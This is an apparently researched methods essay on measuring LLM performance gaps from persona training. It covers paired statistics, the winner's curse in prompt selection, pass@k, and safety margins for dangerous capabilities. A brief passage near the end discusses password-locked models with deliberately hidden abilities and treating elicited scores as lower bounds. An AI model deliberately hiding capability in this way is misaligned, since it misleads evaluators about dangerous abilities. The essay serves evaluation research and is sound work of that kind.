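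For equal elicitation, an evaluator should search for a good prompt for each model separately, using the same number of candidate prompts, tokens and hours of staff time. Using the same prompt for every model can skew the comparison. In *State of What Art?*, replacing a final full stop with a colon raised one model's score on a simple writing task from 4% to 65%, and lowered another model's score on a similar task from 61% to 19%. Those models are old, but a prompt tuned on the original model may still suit it better than the persona-trained one.

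A drop in maximal performance is easy to miss when the gap is small. If the persona-trained model scored 78 by default and 80 elicited, the gap would be only 2 points, and its everyday answers would seem close to its best. But its elicited score would have fallen by 10 points, from 90. A small gap is a good sign only if the elicited score has not dropped. A careful persona might instead score 86 by default and 90 elicited, closing most of the gap by improving everyday answers.

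The questions also have to leave room for a difference. If both models score 99% under elicitation, the test can hardly detect damage.

### When there is no original to test

Companies rarely release the version of a model from just before persona training. An older model from the same company is a poor substitute, since it probably differs in its pretraining data and much else.

An evaluator can still measure G for the finished model and try to find out how much of it comes from the persona's habits. Suppose a friendly, brief model scores 70 by default, 79 when told to drop the friendly tone and write as much as it needs, and 89 after a full search. The 9 points gained from the first change may reflect masking by the persona, but they don't prove it, because the original model, which is unavailable, might have gained from the same instruction. The evaluator can't measure damage, since nobody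 knows whether the model could once have scored 95.

An evaluator with access to the weights can remove the persona by fine-tuning the model on neutral replies about unrelated subjects. This is still elicitation, and doesn't recreate the original model. If the persona comes partly from the product's system prompt, the evaluator can test the same model with and without that prompt to measure how much of the gap the prompt causes. In every other case, the evaluator should report the gap without attributing it to a cause.

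### Is a one-point loss real?

With 500 questions and one answer to each, a loss of one point is far too small to detect by comparing averages. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between 90% and 89% is about 1.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 2.8 points to a loss of 4.8. The 9-point growth in the gap combines four noisy scores, so its interval is wider, from about 2.5 to 15.5 points. The evaluator could conclude that the persona-trained model has a larger gap, but not that persona training damaged it.

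Better analysis of the same test can narrow these intervals a lot. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers reduces prediction noise. Comparing two models question by question, called pairing, reduces data noise because similar models tend to do poorly on the same questions.

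Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a difference in simple averages must reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Using either pairing or repeated answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing should work especially well for an original model and its persona-trained version, since they share most of their training.

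A model that answers each of 500 questions ten times has still been tested on only 500 questions. Treating its answers as 5,000 separate questions makes the result look more precise than it is. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, cites evidence that correct standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. The simplest fix is to average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error. For three models at once, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired comparison to repeated-measures analysis of variance, which reduces to the ordinary paired test when there are only two models.

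*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two further safeguards. One is a null test, in which the evaluator compares two samples from the same model. Any "effect" in that comparison is a fault in the method. The other is an equivalence bound fixed in advance. An evaluator might decide that a loss of under 2 points is negligible, and then report "no meaningful damage" only if the whole confidence interval lies within 2 points of zero. The interval above does not meet this condition, even though the estimate is only 1 point.

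### The best of twenty prompts

Most elicitation means trying several prompts and keeping the best. *State of What Art?* recommends the maximum score over prompts for developers who will put every input into one fixed template, and the average score for those who want to know how robust a model is. The two can be far apart. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B both had a maximum of 0.74, but their averages were 0.17 and 0.15.

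The average across prompts is not necessarily typical performance, since it depends on who wrote the prompts. *Evalita-LLM* (Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues, 2025) scores every task in an Italian benchmark with several prompts, but first discards any that none of its trial models understood. This filtering is sensible for a benchmark, but it probably raises the average, and real users' prompts are not filtered this way.

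*State of What Art?* also defines a combined score, the maximum multiplied by one minus the difference between the maximum and the average. For Falcon this is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. A model that scored 0.32 with every prompt would get the same combined score, which is a good reason to publish both the maximum and the average.

The highest score among several prompts tends to overstate maximum performance, because luck raises some scores. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 70%, and the evaluator tests each on 100 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which is 8.6 points here. An exact calculation gives slightly less, so the top score should be about 78%. The evaluator would report a gap of about 8 points between average and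 maximum performance, even though all the prompts are equally good.

This is the winner's curse. The effect is smaller when the errors are correlated, as they usually are when every prompt is tested on the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two prompts' errors, the expected best score is about 76%. The effect is also smaller if one prompt really is much better than the rest. Luck can't explain the rhyming result, for example. *State of What Art?* tried roughly 240 prompts per task of this kind on 100 samples each. If all of them had a true accuracy of 17%, the best would have scored a little under 30%, but it scored 74%.

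If an evaluator searches equally hard for the best prompt for each of two models, luck raises both scores by similar amounts, which mostly cancel out in the comparison. But an evaluator who tries 20 prompts on the persona-trained model and only one on the original could hide several points of real damage.

### Choosing on one sample and scoring on another

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on another. In the example, the chosen prompt would then average 70% on the second set, as it should. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that separate data are necessary even though the model's weights never change during a prompt search, because the bias comes from choosing the prompt.

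Automated searches make the problem worse because they reuse the same few questions many times. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and kept a rewrite whenever it scored higher. When the search used 16 questions for selection, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on questions the search had never used. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points above. Rescoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points, so the second set has to be large as well as fresh.

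For ordinary prompt searches with more questions, the bias is likely to be a few points at most. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to choose it was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Part of that difference is not bias, because the reference gives weight to every shortlisted prompt, so a truly better prompt would also beat it. At their settings, a prompt that scores 40% gets a weight of only about 0.52, against 0.48 for one that scores 30%. A fairer comparison is with their simple split, which chose a prompt on one part of the questions and scored it on the rest. The winner's score was 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than the score from the split.

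When the true gain from tuning a prompt is small, even a bias of this size can lead a developer to conclude that the tuned prompt beats the default when it is slightly worse.

Splitting wastes questions, which matters if there are only 100. The evaluator can swap the two halves and average the results. Another option is the correction that Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, developed for leaderboards, where the top model is also a lucky winner. It works roughly as follows:

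1. Draw a random sample of m questions from the full set of N, with m well below N and repeats allowed.
2. Find the winner on that sample, and record how far its score there exceeds its score on the full set.
3. Repeat thousands of times and average the excess.
4. Multiply by √(m/N), because scores on the full set are less noisy, and subtract the result from the reported score.

On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. When Xu and colleagues chose winners on half the tasks and checked them on the other half, the correction cut the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. The same procedure should work with prompts in place of models.

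### Success in k attempts

Evaluators who sample a model repeatedly often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89.

The formula applies to one question at a time, and using the average p for a whole test can give a badly wrong result. If p is 0.4 on half the questions and zero on the rest, the average is still 0.2, but pass@10 is only about 0.50. Evaluators should therefore calculate pass@k for each question and then average the results. For a question with n sampled answers, the standard unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one right answer. If one of five answers is right, 4 of the 10 possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.4.

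A pass@10 of 0.89 counts as usable ability only if somebody can recognise the right answer. A user who picks one of the ten at random has a 20% chance of getting a right one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the shortfall as pass@k minus the success rate of the chosen answer, which is zero only if the checker always finds a right answer when there is one. The relevant score for maximal performance is the success rate of the chosen answer.

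*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that on a 50-problem mathematics contest, the open model gpt-oss-120b had at least one right answer among 20 attempts on about 45.5 problems. The best entry that took a majority vote over eight attempts scored 42. Some of this gap may come from the larger number of attempts. But the 42 was a lucky result, since the same setup averaged 39.3 over repeated runs and had only about a 5.6% chance of reaching 42 in any one run. Over 42 runs, the chance of reaching that score at least once is about 91%.

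Feedback can matter as much as the number of attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models submit answers repeatedly to hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmission raised scores by 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Even the smaller gain reflects lenient scoring, because a question counted as solved if any submission was right. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most of the study's benchmarks. The larger gain may be realistic for hacking, since a hacker finds out at once whether an attack worked.

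Guessing also raises pass@k when k is large. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them, on which an ordinary model reached a pass@k of 1 after 8,192 attempts. They propose reporting the share of questions that a model gets right in at least a given proportion of attempts, such as 20% or 80%. This measure would suit persona research. If a persona made a model answer many questions correctly only occasionally instead of nearly always, the share at 80% would fall sharply while the share at 20% held steady, as we would expect from masking.

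Some training produces the opposite pattern described earlier, raising everyday scores while lowering the ceiling. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers, which can raise the score on a single attempt while lowering pass@256. It recommends publishing the whole curve, from 1 attempt to 256. Dragoi and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a model that varies its guesses more will look better at 256 attempts.

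Sampling every question thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so evaluators may want to forecast pass@k from fewer attempts. A common method fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, then extends it to larger k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show why this often fails. The points on the line come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and the trend at small k may not continue. Their alternative estimates how p varies between questions using beta distributions, a flexible family of curves, and calculates pass@k from that. They also sample the hardest questions more often, because those largely determine pass@k at high k. Their forecasts were more accurate than the older ones, but the method assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover a model that learns from its failures.

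### How far above the score might the ceiling be?

Luck can make a measured maximum too high. Testing on fresh questions removes that bias, and the remaining error is mostly underestimation, because a better elicitation method may exist that nobody tried. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its safety framework, calls any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

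An evaluator can judge whether a better score is within easy reach by plotting performance against effort. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of hacking tasks that leading models could manage from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14. While the curve is still rising, an evaluator can infer little from a score about where performance will level off.

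McFadyen and colleagues use a simple test for levelling off. If S(B) is the score at the full budget B, then:

growth per tenfold increase = (S(B) − S(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

A score that rises from 62.0 to 62.6 when the budget doubles grows by about 2 points per tenfold increase. Growth below 1 point per tenfold increase is classed as weak. A tenfold increase over the usual budget added 11.7 points on FrontierMath's research-level problems, while a far larger increase added only 0.3 on HealthBench's medical conversations. A flat curve shows only that more of the same effort won't help. For example, a persona that declines to guess could keep the curve flat at any budget until someone changes the prompt.

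For dangerous abilities, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping a conservative safety margin. The harder problem is choosing its size. There are at least four approaches, and they cover different errors:

- **Sampling error.** Use the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the score. This is easy, but allows only for chance, not for better methods.
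- **More effort.** Extend the curve to the budget that a misuser could afford. AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rose by about the same amount with each doubling of tokens, so three more doublings at 3 points each would suggest a margin of 9 points. Such forecasts are fragile. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studies training instead of elicitation, fitted two curves that matched the data equally well and then diverged beyond it.
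- **Known ceilings.** Try the same methods on models with deliberately hidden abilities, such as password-locked ones, and see how much they recover.
- **A stronger search than the attacker's.** *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers this option but thinks it is probably too conservative, and says that how much elicitation is enough remains an open question.

Combining the first and third approaches gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. Suppose a model completes 60% of 400 dangerous tasks, which puts the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval at 64%. If the same methods recovered as little as 80% of the known ceiling in locked models, the true ceiling could be about 64 / 0.8, or 80%. A company with a danger threshold of 75% therefore shouldn't be reassured by the 60%. The calculation assumes that the locked models resemble the real one, which is doubtful, but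 it is better than choosing a margin by intuition.

The margin belongs in the safety decision, not in the performance gap. Adding 20 points to M before subtracting T would make everyday use look far less informative than anyone has shown it to be.

### What to report

The list below continues the invented example and would let another evaluator repeat the comparison or try to improve on it. Such a list should also include failed methods, as in the AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol, under which researchers report negative results as well as positive ones.

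| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact release and test date for the original, control and persona-trained models |
| Persona | Friendly and brief, from fine-tuning; no persona in the system prompt |
| Prompt | Full text of the default prompt and of the chosen one |
| Reasoning effort | Medium by default, high when elicited |
| Samples | 500 final questions, ten answers to each, averaged by question |
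| Selection | 20 prompts per model, chosen on 200 separate questions; one submitted answer per attempt, with no checker |
| Budget | $2,000 and two days of work per model; score still rising by 2 points per tenfold increase in tokens |
| Failed methods | Worked examples lowered the persona-trained model's score |
| Both scores | Original 80 and 90, control 78 and 89, persona-trained 70 and 89, with confidence intervals for the differences and refusals counted separately |
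| Safety margin | None for the product comparison; stated separately from M for dangerous tasks |
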